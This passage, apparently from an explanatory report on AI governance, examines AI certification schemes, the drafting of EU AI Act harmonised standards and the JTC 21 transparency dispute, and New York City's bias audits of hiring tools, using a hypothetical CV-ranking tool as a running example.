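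A slide presentation by Neppel, Schabus and colleagues (2022), in *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, shows that in the pilot the company described the system and supplied the evidence, while an IEEE panel rated the risk, selected the criteria and judged the case. The current process instead gives the final review to a separate certifier.

The panel commented on each of the 43 criteria, suggested improvements and confirmed that the case justified certification. IEEE SA's account doesn't include the full list of criteria, the grades for individual criteria, the suggested improvements or the software's error rate, so outsiders can't tell how well the system did. A reader who was thinking of using the framework asked below the article for the whole report, and no reply appears there.

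The announcement was also broader than the certificate. IEEE SA's *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021) presents Vienna as the first city in the world to earn the mark, but the experts had examined only one email sorter at one city-owned company. Schabus considers the framework practical for companies and strict enough to protect the public. He is well placed to judge whether it is practical, but a low-risk system whose work a person always checks provides little evidence of whether the framework is strict enough. The CV tool would be a much harder test, because nobody reads most of the applications it ranks low.

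### Where IEEE and ISO/IEC documents fit together

Soler Garrido and colleagues did their review to help European standards writers, who were about to start work on the AI Act and expected to rely mainly on ISO and IEC. They examined eight IEEE documents, several of them still drafts, and found three especially useful. For each of the three, ISO and IEC had material on the same subject that took a different approach.

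| Subject | IEEE document | ISO/IEC document |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 7003: how bias arises, for example through omission, with steps for finding and reducing it | TR 24027: where bias comes from (people, data or engineering), with metrics |
| Explanation | 7001: what each group should be able to find out | TS 6254: methods for producing explanations |
| Risk | 7000: designing one product around the people it affects | 23894: managing the risks an organisation faces |

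A vendor of CV-ranking software could therefore use IEEE 7001 to decide that recruiters need an explanation for each ranking, and TS 6254 to choose a method for producing it. The reviewers warned that the draft of TS 6254 didn't compare how mature its methods were, and that some methods might not reflect how a system reached its decision.

Two reviewers scored each document from 0 to 1 on how fully it covered the relevant articles of the proposed AI Act. IEEE 7001 scored 0.75 on record-keeping, where the reviewers had found few standards written for AI, but only 0.22 on transparency, its own subject. The proposed Act requires particular items in a system's instructions for use, while the standard is mostly about explaining behaviour. The scores are expert judgements about the 2021 proposal, so they can't be used to judge compliance with the final law. Some of the gaps have since closed. The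 transparency taxonomy that ISO and IEC were still preparing came out in 2025 as ISO/IEC (2025) 12792, and Europe has adopted it unchanged.

### A Swiss scheme for testing the system itself

Most of the evidence in a Case for Ethics consists of documents. A Swiss project tried to connect certification more directly to software tests. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes the scheme, which Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed with the certification company CertX. They extracted a list of objectives from 38 laws, standards and guidance documents. Each objective has one or more "means of compliance", which can be a procedure the company must have, a document it must keep or a technical method it must apply.

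| Area | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |

One reliability objective, for example, requires the applicant to choose suitable performance metrics, state the performance it expects on training, validation and test data, and justify its choice. The applicant also makes the first assessment of the system's risk, which the certifier then checks. The scheme is therefore much more specific than a management standard about what to measure, but for this objective the applicant still sets its own target.

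The team identified 95 technical methods for carrying out the tests. For reliability, it selected 50 methods and 35 metrics to try out, based on their relevance, their running time, and the computing resources and information they need. Many came from free software libraries. Forster and colleagues note that these libraries had developed largely without reference to regulation, so it wasn't clear which methods suited a compliance check.

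Reliability tests cover regular, robustness and out-of-domain inputs. For the CV tool, a regular case might be an ordinary CV for an office job, and a robustness case might be the same CV with an unusual layout or a scanning error. If the vendor developed the tool for office work, an out-of-domain case might be an application for a warehouse job. This last case tests whether the tool detects that an application is outside its domain, a mismatch that an audit of procedures can miss.

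Forster and colleagues also sort systems into four levels of human involvement, from tools that assist a person to systems that run without one. The CV tool fits two of these levels. Recruiters read the top thirty applications and can disagree with the ranking, but the software in effect decides the rest. A certifier who looked only at how recruiters handle the shortlist would overrate human oversight.

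The scheme's most useful feature may be its automation. When developers change the code or the data, the software retrains the model, runs the tests again and stores the results with that version of the model. A vendor that retrains every month would have test results for all twelve versions each year, whereas an annual certificate would cover only one. Developers could run the system themselves, or a certifier could use it to test a client's model.

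The team tried its methods on two image-recognition systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. Forster and colleagues regard this as a demonstration that the scheme works, but they don't give the scores or say whether either system would have earned a certificate. The trial shows that the tests can run on real systems, but not whether the scheme catches faulty ones, which the planted-fault studies described earlier could test.

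The project also shows which principles are hardest to certify. The team began with reliability and transparency because their tests were easier to automate. Human oversight proved harder because it depends on what people do. The team planned to cover fairness later, and Forster and colleagues observe that it has no universally accepted metrics. They expect language models to need new requirements and methods because the output depends so much on context. As it stands, the scheme could certify that the CV tool reads CVs reliably without checking whether it disadvantages women.

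### Four national approaches

In the United States, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Organisations that follow it set up responsibilities for AI ("govern"), work out the context and the risks ("map"), assess those risks ("measure") and act on them ("manage"). Schiff gives it as an example of a process-based approach. Under "measure", a CV vendor would select and use metrics for bias, but each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. NIST does not certify anyone against the framework.

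In 2025 NIST also began to write early versions of standards, which it calls "zero drafts", on subjects such as testing AI and documenting models and datasets. It plans to collect public comments and then pass the text to a standards body, which takes it through the usual committee stages. This gives people who can't spend years in committee meetings a chance to influence the starting text. The committee can still rewrite that text, and a zero draft has no authority of its own.

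Britain has concentrated on the people who check AI. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, which contains no metrics or thresholds for AI systems. The department considered certifying individual assurance professionals, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms. It favoured certifying professionals in the long term but judged it too early for formal schemes, because the necessary standards were still being developed. It planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assurers need, and set aside £11 million for new assurance methods.

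This caution is reasonable. If Britain had certified auditors of CV tools in 2025, it would have had to test them on methods that experts still dispute, and certification might have made those methods harder to abandon. But a scheme that may exist in a few years is little help to an employer who needs an auditor today. Anybody can offer to audit a CV tool, and the employer has to judge their competence without an official list.

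Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the AI Verify software in 2022, and a foundation has maintained it as an open-source project since 2023. It combines questions about a company's procedures, organised under 11 principles, with technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness. Companies can run it on their own computers, so they don't have to hand over their model or data. The original version handles common models that classify or predict from tables and images, and a companion toolkit called Project Moonshot tests language models.

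AI Verify could calculate the CV tool's error rates for men and women and report them. But the authority deliberately doesn't set ethical standards, so the report has no pass mark, and it doesn't guarantee that a system is free of bias. The company usually tests its own product, so this is a first-party assessment unless someone independent repeats the tests.

Germany has linked its national work to international standards. MISSION KI, Germany's initiative for AI and the data economy, used a joint specification for assessing trustworthiness to develop its own quality and testing standards, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0*. The specification has also gone to an IEEE working group, P8000, to become a standard. The German research organisation Fraunhofer has a guideline that covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability,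 safety and security, and privacy. Forster and colleagues single it out because it combines checks on procedures with technical methods. If the P8000 work succeeds, a CV vendor that follows the German approach may be able to reuse some of its evidence abroad.

### Mapping one framework onto another

A vendor that sells the CV tool in several countries may have to deal with all of these at once. Schiff mentions a study that found more than 250 technical standards in a single laptop. Laptop makers cope because most of those standards cover different things, such as plugs or wireless signals. Many AI frameworks cover the same thing in different words, and companies can struggle to tell which are good or relevant.

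One remedy is a crosswalk, a table that matches the parts of one framework with the corresponding parts of another. NIST and Singapore's authority published one for their two frameworks in October 2023, and Singapore has also mapped AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001. If the vendor has already documented its bias tests for one framework, a crosswalk shows where the same file may be useful in the other. Schiff recommends more crosswalks and suggests that companies adopt frameworks in layers to suit their capacity instead of trying to follow them all.

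Crosswalks need a lot of upkeep. Mapping ten frameworks directly to one another takes 45 tables, one for each pair, and a new edition of one framework makes nine of them outdated. Mapping the other nine to one common framework takes only nine tables, but loses any distinction that the common framework lacks.

A crosswalk also matches requirements by subject, so meeting one requirement does not guarantee meeting its counterpart. For example, two frameworks may both cover fairness, but one may require a procedure for detecting bias while the other requires error rates by sex. The crosswalk would pair these requirements, but a vendor with a written procedure and no data would satisfy only the first.

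Reusing evidence can save a lot of money where requirements match. Suppose five countries each require a ten-day audit of the CV tool, and six of those days cover the same checks. With separate audits, the vendor pays for 50 days. If the countries accept each other's work on the shared checks, it pays for six days plus four in each country, or 26 in total. A large vendor might be able to afford the extra 24 days, but a small one might stay out of some of those countries.

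No mapping can help when the schemes' requirements for the product conflict. One country might require the tool to shortlist men and women at equal rates, and another might require that shortlisted men and women be equally likely to be able to do the job. In the earlier example of groups A and B, meeting either requirement meant missing the other by a wide margin. The vendor might then have to sell two versions, each of which would fail the other country's audit.

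## How does EU law use standards, and who writes them?

The EU tries to prevent such conflicts among its members with a single law and a single set of supporting standards. The AI Act lists what a high-risk system has to achieve, mostly in general terms, and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies. A vendor that follows the right standards should be able to sell the CV tool in any EU country without proving separately in each that it complies.

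The EU has regulated products such as toys and medical devices in this way since 1985. But *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites researchers who consider the AI Act the first law to use such standards to show that products respect fundamental rights. A laboratory can time how fast a toy burns, but it has no comparable test for whether a hiring tool respects an applicant's right to equal treatment.

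### From a legal requirement to a presumption of conformity

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, which for the CV tool is the vendor. The article doesn't specify how to measure bias or how much is too much.

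The European Commission, the EU's executive, can ask a European standards organisation to supply that detail. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, which had set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission left out a third organisation, ETSI, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. JTC 21's experts draft the standards in five working groups, and the national standards bodies vote on them. Seven Commission officials observe the work and explain the law to the experts, but do not draft or vote.

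Once a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the Act and the request. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Following the standard brings a presumption of conformity only after this citation. Authorities must then start by assuming that a product made to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

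The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements addressed by the standard, or by the part of it that the provider follows, as the European Commission notes in its revised request. A vendor of CV-screening software that conforms to a record-keeping standard still has to show that its training data meets the Act's requirements. The presumption also applies only to the AI Act, so a rejected applicant can still sue under equality law. A regulator with good evidence against the tool can still act. Following the standards is voluntary, but a vendor that prefers its own method has to prove that the method satisfies the Act, and few small companies will want to do that.

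The European Commission's final check partly determines how demanding the standards are. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that its own staff would do this check using an existing checklist. Under this checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. On a strict reading, a bias standard that only told vendors to take suitable steps would fail, while one that prescribed a reproducible way to compare shortlisting rates might pass even if it set no threshold.

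About a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts in February 2025. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

If standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications itself. These give the same presumption of conformity, but the Commission adopts them as legislation, so they don't depend on agreement in JTC 21. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use this power. It was considering filling the gaps with guidance, which would carry no presumption of conformity, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards failed its review.

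### When a provider may assess itself

Most providers of high-risk systems can do their own conformity assessment. Article 43 of the 2024 AI Act makes this the rule for the sensitive uses listed in an annex, including hiring, education and credit scoring. A vendor of CV-screening software, for example, checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and puts a CE mark on the product. It can do this whether or not it followed a harmonised standard. ISO/IEC vocabulary calls this a first-party assessment, so the CE mark doesn't tell an employer that an independent body has certified the product.

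Biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, are the exception within that annex. Their providers may assess the systems themselves only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications in full. If none exist, or a provider follows them only in part, the provider must have the system examined by a notified body, a testing and certification organisation that a member state has designated for this work. For AI that forms part of a product already under EU safety law, the provider follows that product's usual procedure, which for many medical devices also involves a notified body.

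The missing standards affect providers differently. Without them, the maker of a face-recognition system cannot assess its own system. The CV vendor still can, but it has no agreed method to apply, and no outsider has to look at its file before the tool goes on sale. A vendor that substantially modifies its tool must repeat the assessment, although for systems that keep learning in use, the Act exempts changes that the vendor planned and documented from the start.

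### Two missed deadlines and a postponement

The Commission made its request on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In June 2025, the Commission updated the request and moved the deadline to August. They missed that deadline too, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, last updated in October 2026.

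In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to speed up work on the standards, aiming to have them ready by the end of 2026. A small group would finish the six most delayed drafts, and any standard that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote that normally follows. The drafts would still go to the working groups for final comments, and the enquiry would stay open to everyone.

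Skipping the formal vote on a standard disadvantages people outside the committee, because JTC 21 then deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If a parents' organisation pointed out that a draft on bias ignored career gaps, the objection could be right and still have no effect on the first edition, which vendors would be using when the law takes effect.

The EU's legislators then postponed the law's rules for high-risk systems through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the standards were missing. European Parliament Research says the Council and the Parliament adopted the regulation on 29 May 2026, but *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) places the Parliament's vote in June.

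The rules for hiring software and the other listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Raposo, who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. People who want strict rules object to the delay because an applicant whom the CV tool rejects in early 2027 won't have the protection she would have had under the original timetable.

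Whether the extra time is enough depends on when JTC 21 finishes the standards. If it met its target, vendors would have about eleven months between the last standard and the first deadline, minus the time the Commission takes for its review.

### The first standard and the ones still missing

The first of the requested standards, EN 18286:2026, came out in October 2026. It covers quality management, which Article 17 of the Act requires of every provider of a high-risk system. Under that article, the CV vendor needs written procedures, including for testing the tool before and after release, managing data, monitoring the tool once employers use it, and reporting serious incidents. A vendor that follows EN 18286 gets no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal lists the standard, which is a separate step from publication by CEN and CENELEC, although European Parliament Research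 already calls it a harmonised standard.

JTC 21 spent more than a year arguing about whether to use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing management standard for AI. An expert who sits on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that American interests and large technology companies pushed hard to use it. A Microsoft employee had edited the ISO/IEC text and was also the editor for this item in JTC 21. The members eventually agreed to go through the standard line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and departing from it elsewhere.

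The European Commission also examined ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, because its concept of risk and its overall purpose differed too much from the Act's. The Commission reads ISO/IEC 42001 as concerning risk to the organisation, whereas the Act concerns risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the CV vendor found that correcting the ranking of parents would lose it a large customer, it could weigh the lost revenue against the harm to parents when managing organisational risk, but the Act's definition of risk doesn't include lost revenue. This contrast is a little overstated, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment.

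EN 18286 is a management standard, but it ties a company's procedures to the AI Act's requirements for each system. The standards for the AI systems themselves were all still in development in October 2026.

The Commission's request covers ten subjects, three of which fall under Article 15.

| Article | Subject | A question that a standard could settle for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | How does the vendor decide which risks to applicants are acceptable? |
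| 10 | Data and data governance | Do the training data include enough people with foreign degrees? |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Which rankings does the tool have to log? |
| 13 | Transparency | What must the vendor tell employers about the tool's limits? |
| 14 | Human oversight | Can recruiters notice a bad ranking and override it? |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | How often may the tool misread a CV? |
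| 17 | Quality management (EN 18286) | Who tests each version, and who can withdraw it? |
| 43 | Conformity assessment | How does the vendor check its own compliance? |

Finished standards may not answer all of these questions. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to focus on a process rather than a specific outcome, which makes the outcome harder to enforce.

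### Why general-purpose models have only a code

The Act covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, in a separate chapter that has applied since August 2025. Harmonised standards could support this chapter too, but by October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked for any. Instead, it directs the companies to a Code of Practice, which it presents as a comparable tool. European Parliament Research points out that the Code isn't equivalent, because only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity.

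EU lawmakers chose a code of practice for the AI Act mainly because it could be ready sooner than standards. A member of a non-profit who works on the standards described the code to Corporate Europe Observatory as a stop-gap and "standards-light". Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in the drafting, and the Commission received 430 submissions. Independent experts chaired the work, but model providers had workshops with the chairs that other participants couldn't attend. Providers don't have to sign the code.

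If the CV vendor builds its tool on another company's language model, the code concerns that company. The vendor still has to show that the tool meets the high-risk requirements, and the other company may not have tested the model on CVs.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. It found 143 people, mainly by searching LinkedIn for those who mentioned the committee or whom others described as involved.

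| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, most of which had a single representative. Nearly a quarter worked for American companies, some of which had several representatives, including Microsoft and IBM with four each. Huawei, the only Chinese company in the sample, also had four.

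These figures have a wide margin of error. The Commission has put the number of experts at more than 200, so the list is incomplete, and Corporate Europe Observatory couldn't confirm everyone's membership. If the committee had exactly 200 members and none of the 57 missing ones worked for a company or consultancy, the business share would be 39%. If all of them did, it would be about 68%. There is also an obvious reason to suspect a bias in who mentions the committee online, although Corporate Europe Observatory sees none. Consultants can win clients by advertising that they help write the standards for the AI Act, while civil servants gain much less.

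In March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent its members a questionnaire. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. But two months earlier, the Commission had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

The word "independents" may explain part of the difference. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample counted as independent, the corporate share would fall to 38%, leaving 62% for everyone else. The questionnaire's results are behind a login, so outsiders can't check how consultants were classified or how many members replied. The classification matters because consultants don't have to disclose publicly whose interests they represent.

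Neither count measures influence, because experts in the working groups speak for themselves, while the national bodies vote and take their positions from national committees. In the French, British and Dutch committees on AI, companies supply more than half of the members, and only two of the 89 British members come from civil society. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One experienced participant described discovering that people from seven countries who backed the same view "all have the same line manager". That account is anonymous, but a former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC also recalled experts from one company defending each other's comments on behalf of different countries.

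Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, and JTC 21 held its February 2024 plenary in the company's Dublin office. Amazon sponsored a later plenary in Turin. Heading a delegation doesn't give a company a vote, because the head has to present the position the national committee agreed on, but it does give the company's staff a say in how and when to raise an objection.

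The same companies also influence European standards through international ones. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was preparing closely resembled ISO/IEC standards, and six of the seven ISO/IEC editors whom Corporate Europe Observatory could identify worked for companies. Much of the wording in a European draft may already be years old when a trade union first sees it.

The Commission defends companies' role in writing standards by arguing that translating law into technical specifications takes industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the result. This is reasonable, since a committee without anyone who had built a hiring tool would probably write tests that nobody could run. But it doesn't explain why it should be hard to find out how many companies take part and what their affiliations are.

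### What it costs to take part

A group usually has to pay a membership fee to the national standards body to join a national delegation, and experts generally cover their own travel and hotels. The larger burden is the work itself, because drafts take years and meetings are frequent. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that just gathering the unions' comments while attending meetings was a full-time job. Another non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. An official active in one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work in practice and no more than five did the writing.

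EU law gives four organisations the right to take part in standard-setting, without a vote, on behalf of interests that businesses tend to overlook. They receive public money, which has to cover their work on standards for products from toys to batteries, as well as AI. The amounts below are annual averages from the Commission's reply.

| Organisation | Represents | EU funding | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
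| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the group writing the risk and quality-management standards |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

The Commission's evaluation found that this funding covers most of the organisations' costs, but that long procedures and the cost of taking part still held them back. The four organisations also have no automatic right to join the ISO/IEC committees where many of the drafts begin, and joining would roughly double their work.

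Small-business and civil society groups still have influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for some of the most important texts, and civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had improved the protection of fundamental rights. The children's rights organisation 5Rights and the equality network Equinet are also active. A determined expert can change a working group's draft if she can afford to keep attending meetings.

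### Two court rulings on the status of standards

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice bear on whether private bodies can keep this process closed to outsiders. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose from an Irish builder's claim that a supplier's stone had damaged a building. The Court held that it could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone because the standard formed part of EU law, even though a private organisation had written it. The Court relied on the fact that the Commission requests the standard, must subject the work to "detailed monitoring", and decides whether to cite the result.

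Two non-profits asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused because standards bodies sell these documents and hold copyright in them. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the Court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, since people need to be able to read the law.

Once the Commission cites a bias standard for the AI Act, an applicant whom the CV tool rejected could therefore ask to see the standard and learn which tests the vendor was supposed to run. She might then want to know why JTC 21 chose those tests, who proposed them and who objected. The Court didn't decide whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes or lists of participants. That question became the main issue in a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory.

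### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, make minutes and working documents accessible, and secure a better balance of interests. These rules would resemble those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Ombudsman can investigate only EU bodies, so the case (1974/2025/MIK) was about the Commission's supervision and not directly about CEN or CENELEC.

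Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened the inquiry on 26 September with a letter of 13 questions titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it wasn't responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. She found this hard to reconcile with recent case law.

Earlier, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had called transparency a key principle of standard-setting and pointed to the code of conduct that every participant must respect. Under that code, participants who use information from a meeting that isn't in the official minutes must not reveal the identity or affiliation of other participants, much like the usual rule for off-the-record discussions. Corporate Europe Observatory left out the condition about the minutes when it quoted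 the code as a secrecy rule. But other rules do keep working documents inside the participating bodies, and even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is meant to open up the process, says that current projects are confidential.

The Commission's reply of 12 February 2026 accepted that it had to monitor the work closely and check the results, but maintained that the technical content belonged to the standards bodies. It rejected most of the demands:

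- On minutes and agendas, it argued that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so the 2024 ruling doesn't apply, and that disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.
- On affiliations, it said that it holds no such information, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.
- On conflicts of interest, it objected that the rules for expert groups would exclude anyone whose company sells AI, and with them much of the expertise.

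The last argument is the strongest, but it answers only part of the complaint. Rules on conflicts of interest could exclude an engineer who works for a CV vendor, but a public list of employers would disclose whom she works for without excluding her. The point about affiliations is weaker, since the Commission could ask for information it doesn't hold. The Commission had also told Corporate Europe Observatory that it doesn't receive minutes directly, although five officials in the unit that supervises the Act can log in to JTC 21's folders.

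Anjinho wasn't fully satisfied either. In her April 2026 letter as European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she credited the Commission with clarifying how it monitors the committee and what it had done to make the process inclusive. But she asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents about their work.

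The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, subjects the standards to meaningful review before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. The Ombudsman also stressed that procedures for designing such measures need to be transparent, encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions.

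The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the outcome two days later, under a headline that gives the request more prominence than the finding in the Commission's favour. Anjinho accepted the Commission's supervision but thought more should be done on openness. Her suggestions don't bind the Commission, CEN or CENELEC, so the membership of JTC 21 can stay unpublished unless one of them decides to publish it or the law changes.

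### The reform proposed in October 2026

Seven weeks before the Ombudsman's decision, the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation, which EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises. It would set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests and clarify when the Commission can use common specifications instead. It would also let interim documents support conformity until the full standard is ready. Other organisations could contribute where the work is urgent or highly specialised, and the EU could make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system.

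The Commission expects these measures to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. Even at that pace, the AI standards requested in May 2023 would not be ready until May 2027, about two years after the original deadline.

The proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to involve small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities. It also contains transparency and accountability requirements, which could matter more than the Ombudsman's suggestions because the Commission's main excuse has been that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules. A legal duty would remove that excuse, provided it covered the minutes and the experts' employers. The proposal would also write the Court's ruling on access into legislation, with free public repositories of standards developed under EU law.

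Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission vice-president who presented the plan, defended it mainly on grounds of competitiveness, saying that Europe must keep setting the rules instead of following standards designed elsewhere. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer organisation BEUC had instead asked for product laws detailed enough to leave standards bodies little discretion, and for an independent check that new proposals didn't hand lawmaking over to those bodies. It also wanted the Commission to be able to require, when requesting a standard, that it be drafted only within the European system.

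The October proposal partly meets those demands on participation and access, but its greater use of outside specifications works against them. That change might let a useful IEEE method reach European vendors sooner, but it could also bring in texts from committees where European consumer groups and trade unions have no seat. The Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal and can change any of it. The AI standards now in draft will probably be finished under the existing rules.

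## What happened where audits were required?

The AI Act's rules for hiring software won't apply until December 2027, but some algorithmic systems already have to undergo an audit or a validation study. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, American forensic laboratories have to validate the software they use to interpret DNA, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms.

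### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has prohibited employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. If the tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If it scores them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor then uses these figures to calculate each group's impact ratio. The audit does not cover age, disability or pregnancy, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) cites research that links this omission to industry lobbying.

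The rules that accompany the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) exclude auditors who helped to build, sell or use the tool, and those who have a job at, or a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. They don't require auditors to have any qualification or accreditation, and they leave much of the method up to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the auditor has to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, and may leave out some past data if the published summary discloses this.

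The employer must post a summary of the results in the employment section of its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer that published an impact ratio of 0.30 for women would still comply, although it would also give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim under other laws.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and transparency notices on the websites of 391 employers. They found reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues put the number of unique audit reports at 13, presumably because some employers had posted the same one.

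Fewer than 5% of the employers had therefore published an audit, but the rest didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. New York City's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or letting it overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters read the CV tool's top thirty applications could say that the ranking is one consideration among several. The employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to report that decision to anyone.

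A website without an audit could belong to an employer that uses no such tool, one that has decided its tool is out of scope, or one that is ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". This uncertainty also makes the published results hard to interpret. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports they found, 96% were above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring tools in New York select people from different demographic groups at similar rates. But employers with worse results had more reason to conclude that the law didn't apply to them, and nobody knows how many did.

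### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register and employers put the reports in different parts of their websites. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These came from about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Not all such software falls under the law, so this comparison has the same weakness as the count of 391 employers.

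The most serious problem in the reports was missing data on applicants' sex and race. Suppose 200 men, 200 women and 100 people who don't state their sex apply for jobs, and the CV tool selects 100 of the men, 90 of the women and 40 of the rest. The published impact ratio for women would be 0.45/0.50 = 0.90. If the 40 selected from the last group were all men and the 60 rejected were all women, the true ratio would be about 0.59. This is the extreme case, but it is consistent with the published figures. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools with acceptable ratios could have been below four-fifths once they allowed for the missing data.

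The median is also a poor test of a ranking. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. The top 30, which may be all the recruiters read, could still be 24 men and 6 women, a ratio of 0.25. Other reports pooled data in ways that readers couldn't follow or relied on test data instead of data from real applicants.

Some employers also posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The researchers had to drop one report because it disappeared before they had saved it properly. Two members of the team work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on these issues, but the team published its data and code, so others can check the findings. Firms that sell these audits have similar complaints. While building software to automate compliance, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025)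 encountered problems with the law's metrics, the groups it covers and the reliability of the data, which they describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks.

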